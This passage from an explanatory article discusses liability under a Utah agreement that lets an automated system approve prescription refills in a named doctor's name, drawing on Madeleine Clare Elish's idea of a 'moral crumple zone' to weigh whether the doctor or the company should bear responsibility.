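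The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement partly addresses this problem. The state's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor relied on the system and did not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. But the agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing the doctor over a decision she did not make.

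The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This can happen in co-pilot mode too. A doctor with hundreds of renewals in her queue legally decides each one, but she may have only a few seconds for each and see only what the software collected.

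The state says physicians approve refills either directly or through a protocol they set for the system. If the named doctor chooses the drugs and the referral rules, sees the errors and can halt the system, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for how it performs. If the company makes those choices and pays to use her name, the company should bear most of the responsibility.
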